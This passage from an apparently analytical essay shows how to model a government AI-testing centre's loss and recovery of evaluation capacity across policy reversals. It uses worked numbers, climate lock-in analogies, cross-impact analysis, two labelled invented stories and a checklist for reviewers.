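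How a scenario should model a testing body depends largely on whether the government can still recruit experienced people after a reversal. If it can, fixed rates are appropriate and recovery is likely to be slow. If specialists avoid government jobs because they saw what happened to the last team, a threshold like Battu's is more realistic.

### What climate scenarios already do

Climate modellers have for years made later stages of a scenario depend on earlier ones, because power stations last for decades. In the "delayed transition" scenario of the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, annual emissions do not fall until 2030. Governments then need much stronger policies to keep warming below 2°C than if they had started early.

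Bertram, Johnson, Luderer and colleagues (2015), in *Carbon Lock-in through Capital Stock Inertia Associated with Weak Near-term Climate Policies*, examined this kind of delay in nine energy-economy models. The models track what countries have built, so a coal plant opened in 2025 with a forty-year design life is still there in 2050 unless someone pays to close it early. The extra emissions under weak policies came mainly from coal-fired electricity. In these models, meeting the same long-term target after 2030 required retiring a large amount of coal capacity early and expanding low-carbon energy quickly.

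AI scenarios can use the same order of calculation as climate scenarios. The modeller first works out what exists at the end of the weak-policy period, then applies the new policy to it. In a climate scenario, the coal plants already built are still there when a tougher policy begins in 2030. Similarly, in an AI scenario, a new president in 2029 has to start with whatever experienced testers are available at that time.

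In the climate models, the main problem is what people built during the delay. A hands-off period in AI policy would also leave things behind, such as hospitals and banks that depend on systems nobody tested. Some effects could be irreversible, since no later government could recall every copy of an open model that thousands of people had downloaded. Writers of AI scenarios could easily miss these effects if their carry-over list covers only government bodies.

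Climate modellers have better data, though. They know roughly how many coal plants there are, how old each one is and what it costs to replace. There is no comparable register of people who can test AI models.

### Which combinations hold together?

A scenario with several carried-over quantities can end up with a combination that makes no sense, such as an expert testing team that has gone ten years without models to test. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle set out in *Cross-impact Balances* (2006), can catch such combinations. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst adds up the influences on every state, and a combination is consistent if no factor would score higher in a different state.

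Suppose the government wants testing. Its capacity can be high or low, and companies can be open with testers or guarded. The government's stance adds 1 to "high" and to "open" and subtracts 1 from their opposites. High capacity makes companies more open, by 2 points, because skilled testers are useful to them, and low capacity makes them guarded to the same degree. Open companies help testers build capacity, also by 2, and guarded ones hold it down. This gives four combinations:

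| Combination | Capacity scores (high, low) | Company scores (open, guarded) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, open | +3, −3 | +3, −3 | Yes |
| High, guarded | −1, +1 | +3, −3 | No |
| Low, open | +3, −3 | −1, +1 | No |
| Low, guarded | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | Yes |

Two very different situations are consistent with the same policy stance. Hysteresis is therefore possible, since each situation could sustain itself and which one the country was in would depend on its history. If the government pushed harder, so that its stance counted for 3 instead of 1, the "low, guarded" combination would no longer be consistent and only "high, open" would remain.

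The method doesn't show how long a change takes, so it complements the update rule but can't replace it. Its results are also only as reliable as the judgements that go into it. In this example, changing one judgement from 1 to 3 removes the trap, so experts would need to discuss that judgement more than any other.

### Objections to modelling history

If the stance can change every year, two possible stances over twelve years give 4,096 histories, and no minister will read about more than a handful. Writers of ordinary scenarios also start with too many combinations and have ways to reduce them. For its original 2023 set, the Government Office for Science had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts voted for a final five. Histories can be cut the same way, with merging at every step so that the total never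 becomes large. A writer can also drop any history that would not change the reader's decision. For example, a department that would make the same plans after THT as after HHT needs only one of them.

A harder objection to answer is overfitting, which means tailoring a model so closely to one case that it fails on others. The United States is the only country discussed here that has reversed its AI policy and then partly returned to it. That episode is not over, and it is unusual in that a president could revoke the policy alone and many of the testing staff were still on probation. A country that gave the same work to an independent regulator with its own statute might lose far less in a reversal.

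As a precaution, scenario writers can take the rates from older cases, such as the Agriculture Department's relocations, and keep the American AI episode aside as a test. If those rates roughly reproduce what happened to the testing centre in 2025 and 2026, they deserve a little more confidence. At present this test would be weak, because the centre's headcount is not public. The devices should transfer between countries better than particular numbers do. Writers should also run a version without hysteresis to show which conclusions depend on it.

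The charge of false precision also has some merit, because a loss rate of 25% looks like a measurement and readers will remember it long after they forget the caveats. But a memoryless scenario implicitly sets the loss at 100% on the day of a reversal and the rebuilding time at zero, and few people would defend either figure if it were stated.

The best protection against false precision is to use ranges and report where the conclusion changes. Suppose the question is whether a government could test a dangerous model within three months of returning to its old policy. If the answer is no for every loss rate between 10% and 50%, a more exact figure is unnecessary. If the answer changes from yes to no at 30%, it is worth finding out whether the actual rate is above or below that.

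### Rates from records and experts

Personnel records are the best place to start. The annual loss rate is the number of specialists who leave during a year divided by the average number employed. When records cover more than a year, the writer should find the annual retention rate that compounds to the total, rather than divide the total loss by the number of years. A team that keeps half its people after three years has kept about 79% each year, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5, so its annual loss is about 21%, while division would give about 17%.

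Staff losses vary widely across the older cases. The forced relocations suggest losses of 77% at the Bureau of Land Management and roughly 63% in the Agriculture Department, and such moves are probably among the harshest things a government can do to an office short of closing it. NIST's dismissals in March 2025 removed only about 2% of its staff. Writers should therefore choose a loss rate for the specific action in their scenario instead of applying a single rate to every reversal. They should also count completed departures rather than planned ones, because the planned figure at NIST proved far too high.

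A writer can take recovery times from the same cases, with separate figures for headcount and experience. For access to models, the writer could use the ten months between Biden's order and AISI's first agreements with developers as an example of an institute starting with no access.

Records contain little information about skill and none about events that have not happened, so a writer has to ask experts about these. The questions should be about things that somebody could in principle count, such as "Of twenty experienced testers in post on the day of a reversal, how many would still be there a year later?" A broader question, such as "How much capacity would remain?", invites a vague answer. Each expert gives a middle estimate, plus a low and a high figure chosen so that they would be surprised if the true number fell outside that range.

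Experts tend to make such ranges too narrow. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which the analyst also asks them questions with known answers. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should and are still narrow enough to be informative. For a testing body, these questions could be about past staffing changes at other agencies.

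To distinguish hysteresis from slow recovery, a scenario writer needs to ask experts how capacity would return as well as how it would be lost. The writer could ask how many of the testers who left would come back within two years for their old pay and mandate, and how much more pay it would take to replace the rest. If experts consistently say that the old offer would not refill the team, the writer has grounds to include a threshold in the scenario.

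The people best placed to answer are former testers and the company staff who worked with them, but they are few, some are bound by confidentiality, and both groups have reasons to slant their answers. Someone who has just left may overstate the damage, and a company that dislikes testing may claim that a small team is enough. Battu suggests a design that relies less on opinion. Researchers bring similar groups to the same final conditions by different routes, then give them an unfamiliar problem. Nobody could do this with national governments, but an agency could try it with small teams of testers. One team would work continuously, and another would stop for six months and then resume. If they still performed differently on a new model a year later, the difference would be direct evidence of how much an interruption affects later performance.

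## What does a scenario with a reversal and a return look like in numbers?

In this example, which combines several of these devices, a government with a strong testing team turns against testing for two or three years and then wants it back. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

### Two hostile years or three

Evaluation capacity starts at 100 and follows three rules:

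- Under a hostile policy stance, capacity falls by 40% a year.
- Under a supportive stance, it rises by 20 points a year until it is back at 100, but only from a level of 30 or more. Below 30, too few experts remain to train others, so capacity stays where it is.
- The team needs a capacity of 70 to test every major release.

One hostile year leaves 100 × 0.6 = 60, two leave 36 and three leave 21.6.

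If the government turns supportive after two years, the team then takes (70 − 36)/20 = 1.7 years to reach 70 and (100 − 36)/20 = 3.2 years to reach 100, which is a slow recovery.

The team's capacity falls below 30, the point of no return, after about two years and four months of hostility. After three years it is 21.6, and it stays there for as long as the government does only what it did before the reversal, which is hysteresis.

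In a memoryless scenario, capacity is 100 on the day the stance changes in both cases, and a two-year reversal would cause a two-year gap in testing. In the example, capacity drops below 70 about eight months into the reversal and returns to that level 1.7 years after the reversal ends, so the gap lasts three years.

A steady gain of 20 points may be too generous for the first year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* notes that an aircraft maker often can't rehire workers it laid off and has to train new ones. Lockheed's labour hours per aircraft reached their second peak only when output had recovered. A testing team that hires quickly might also get less done per person for a while.

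### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the capacity left at the end of a reversal for four loss rates. The team recovers without help if the remaining capacity is 30 or more.

| Yearly loss | One hostile year | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| 30% | 70 | 49 | 34.3 | 24.0 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

If the team loses 30% a year, a three-year reversal reduces it to 34.3, and it then recovers to 70 in about 1.8 years. If it loses 50% a year, a two-year reversal reduces it to 25, and it does not recover. The highest loss rate from which the team can still recover is about 45% for a two-year reversal, 33% for three years and 26% for a full presidential term. Knowing only that the rate is between 30% and 40% is therefore not enough to tell whether a three-year reversal leads to hysteresis.

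The speed of rebuilding matters less, because it changes how long recovery takes but not whether it happens. At 10 points a year, the team would need 3.4 years to get from 36 to 70.

The threshold of 30 is the most questionable number. Any value from 22 to 36 gives the same two outcomes. With a threshold of 20, the team recovers even after three hostile years and reaches 70 in 2.4 years, but with a threshold of 40, it is stuck after two hostile years.

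Some indirect evidence supports the idea that a weakened team can get stuck. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, studied two software development organisations whose capabilities diverged despite similar settings and technology. In their simulation, well-meaning managers who looked for the best workload by trial and error overloaded their staff, and capabilities eroded. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper on system dynamics, hypothesises that a similar cycle operates in public services such as foster care and mass transit.

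In both works the cause is overload, whereas in the example it is a shortage of teachers. Overload could hurt even a team that is above the threshold. Suppose a returning government orders a team with a capacity of 36 to test every release at once, which leaves its experts half as much time to train recruits. If capacity then rises by 10 points a year instead of 20, recovery takes twice as long.

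The requirement of 70 could also rise. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, said in the Associated Press's November story on the centre (as carried by Argentina's La Nación) that testers used to check only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. Now, he said, they have to examine every step it took, or they may miss a serious mistake. If the requirement rises by 5 points a year from the start of a two-year reversal, it is 80 when the government returns, and the team catches up after 2.9 years instead of 1.7. About a year later the requirement passes 100, so even a government that had never stopped testing would need a bigger team.

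### What a recruitment programme must add

At 21.6, the team is 8.4 points short of the threshold. If 100 points stand for 100 equally skilled testers, the government has to bring in nine people who can already do the work and teach it. Nine new graduates would not help, because the team has nobody to spare to train them.

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at the US testing centre at about $350,000 a year, or about $3.2 million for nine employees. The real figure would probably be higher, because IFP based its estimate on the top of an ordinary federal pay grade and says senior researchers would need more. Staff on loan from other agencies could fill some of the positions more cheaply.

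If hiring takes a year, the team takes two more years to grow from 30 to 70, so it can test every major release three years after the return. The third hostile year adds 1.3 years to that wait, and it also adds the cost of the programme.

The recruits also have to stay long enough. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. In the example, if nine recruits leave as soon as the team reaches 30, it is back where it started. If they stay another five months, the team grows by 8.4 points in that time and remains at the threshold after they leave.

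A programme can also be too small to work. Suppose a team below 30 loses a tenth of its capacity each year instead of holding steady. As it nears 30 it loses about 3 points a year, so a programme that adds 2 points a year never gets it to 30. One that adds 5 gets it there in its fourth year.

### Reporting habits and state laws

Company habits and state laws change during a reversal, as well as capacity. Suppose companies used to tell the testers about dangerous results before each release, although no law required it, and this habit fades by 10% a year under a hostile stance. Suppose also that two states a year pass AI laws during the reversal, and none repeals its law afterwards.

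| On the day the stance turns supportive | Memoryless scenario | After two hostile years | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | 100 | 36 | 21.6 |
| Reporting habits | 100 | 81 | 72.9 |
| New state laws | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Wait until the team can test every major release | None | 1.7 years | Endless without a recruitment programme |

The returning government can test less than the original one could, and it now has to fit its rules around those of the states. Funding for testers and a deal with the states would each address only one of these problems.

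After three years, companies still send nearly three-quarters as many reports as before, but the team receiving them has about a fifth of its old capacity. A government in this position would gain little from pressing companies for more information until it had enough people to read it.

The four state laws show hysteresis even after the two-year reversal. They remain in place, while the team returns to full strength in 3.2 years. One scenario can contain both hysteresis and slow recovery, so a writer should check each quantity separately for hysteresis.

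State laws might not stay in place. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser quoted in thezvi, points out that when the federal government takes responsibility for an area, especially one that affects national security, it usually preempts state law. Colorado also replaced its own AI act before the federal government had overridden anything.

If Congress preempted all the new laws on the day of the return, the constraint would disappear but capacity would still be 36. For the next 1.7 years, companies would be free of the state rules while federal testers could cover only some of their releases. State laws can help a returning government too, because any disclosures they require continue throughout the reversal.

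### Two stories with dates

Two short narratives apply the same figures to invented events. Both begin in January 2029 with a testing centre at full strength, which would first require Congress to fund it far better than it did in 2026.

**Return in January 2031.** A new president takes office in January 2029, ends pre-release testing and freezes hiring at the centre. By autumn, the remaining staff can no longer cover every major release. Companies still report most dangerous results, though a little less often each year. In late 2030 an AI agent shuts down a regional payments network, and in January 2031 the president reverses the policy. The centre has 36% of its old capacity, and its senior testers spend much of the year training recruits. Four states have passed AI laws and refuse to repeal them. The centre is testing every major release again by autumn 2032, a few months before the next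 inauguration, and regains its full capacity in spring 2034.

**Return in January 2032.** The first two years are the same, but the payments failure happens a year later. In May 2031 the centre loses the last experts who had time to teach, although nobody outside notices. When the president changes course in January 2032, NIST advertises the old jobs at the old pay. Few experienced people apply, and newcomers leave because they learn little. Six states now have their own laws. The president asks Congress for money to hire nine experts. If it agrees and the hiring takes a year, the next president inherits a capacity of 30 in January 2033 and can test every major release from January 2035. If it refuses, the centre stays open with about a fifth of its old capacity.

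Readers could tell which story they were in by checking a few public records:

| Signpost | Return in January 2031 | Return in January 2032 | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing jobs at the centre | NIST fills them during 2031 | NIST advertises the same jobs repeatedly in 2032 | NIST's careers page |
| Extra money for experienced recruits | Not needed | In the budget by the end of 2032, or no recovery | Appropriations acts |
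| New state AI laws since January 2029 | Four | Six | State legislature records |
| Tests by the centre before every major release | By autumn 2032 | January 2035 at the earliest | Companies' system cards |

The first signpost is useful because it provides early evidence, but a job notice alone proves little. An agency can advertise a job without filling it, so a repeat of the same notice is worth watching for. System cards are also imperfect evidence, since a company might not mention the centre's tests in them.

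New publications are a poor indicator because they can reflect decisions made long before. The chemistry benchmark that FedScoop covered in October 2026 is an example.

### The example and the American record

The US reversal was shorter than either of these. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order of 2 June 2026 as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. If that date marks the return, the hostile period lasted just over sixteen months, and the example's 40% loss rate would have left a capacity of about 50.

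Nobody outside the government can check that figure, but the public evidence suggests a smaller loss, at least until the spring of 2026. When the centre signed agreements with three more developers that May, NIST described deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. It said that developers frequently gave the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

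"Hostile" may also be the wrong word for those sixteen months. The administration withdrew Biden's policy but kept the centre that did the testing. IFP reports that the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for the centre, compared with the $10 million Congress had provided for 2026, and that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The larger request suggests that the administration did not want the centre to decline.

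Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes several abrupt changes of approach before the order. A scenario with only two stances has to represent all of this as a single change on one date.

The months after June fit the example less well. A supportive stance should have started the rebuilding, but on 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including those for cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security, and none was hiring. The centre had advertised for a research scientist around the start of the year.

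One possible reason is money. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for at most about 28 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The teams may have been full. If so, an American version of the example should treat the budget as a separate input instead of assuming it follows the stance.

The example also leaves out influence over decisions. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but that it was only peripherally involved in that decision. A team at 100 whose results nobody has to act on may do less for safety than a team at 50 that has a say in decisions.

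The American record can't test several of the assumptions:

- The starting level of 100. IFP estimated in May 2026 that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asked of it on AI readiness. The centre was never close to that, so its history doesn't show how a fully equipped team would decline.
- The threshold of 30. There is no sign that the centre came near such a level. AISI also grew from nothing in 2023 and 2024, which the example allows only if its founding counts as a recruitment programme.
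- The recovery rate. Only about six months have passed since the June order, and the centre's leadership was unsettled for most of them.
- The permanence of state laws. California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, and Congress is still arguing about preemption.

The growth of state law is the closest match. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after January 2025, and those laws remained law when the federal government returned to testing. But California had been trying to pass such a law before the reversal, so a count of new laws overstates how many the reversal caused.

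### Errors a reviewer should look for

Most mistakes in a scenario like this are easy to make and hard to see in the finished story. A reviewer should ask for the spreadsheet and look for these:

- The writer subtracts 40 points a year instead of 40%. Two hostile years then leave 20 instead of 36, and a slow recovery turns into hysteresis.
- The spreadsheet adds the year's 20 points first and checks the threshold afterwards. A team at 21.6 jumps to 41.6 and escapes a trap that should have held it.
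- The writer counts the reversal from the election instead of the inauguration. The extra two and a half months are enough to push a reversal of two years and three months past the cut-off.
- The plot ignores the numbers. If a crack government team takes apart a dangerous model in March 2031, the reviewer should ask where it came from, because capacity that month is below 40.
- A signpost appears in both stories. The centre falls behind on testing in autumn 2029 whichever way things go, so a reader who sees this happen learns nothing about which story is coming true.
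- Real and invented figures stand side by side without labels. The $350,000 is a published estimate for an actual office, while the 40% is made up, and a reader who meets both in one paragraph may trust them equally.
- The threshold suits the plot. The reviewer should rerun the scenario with thresholds of 20 and 40, and if the ending changes, the writer should say so next to the result.
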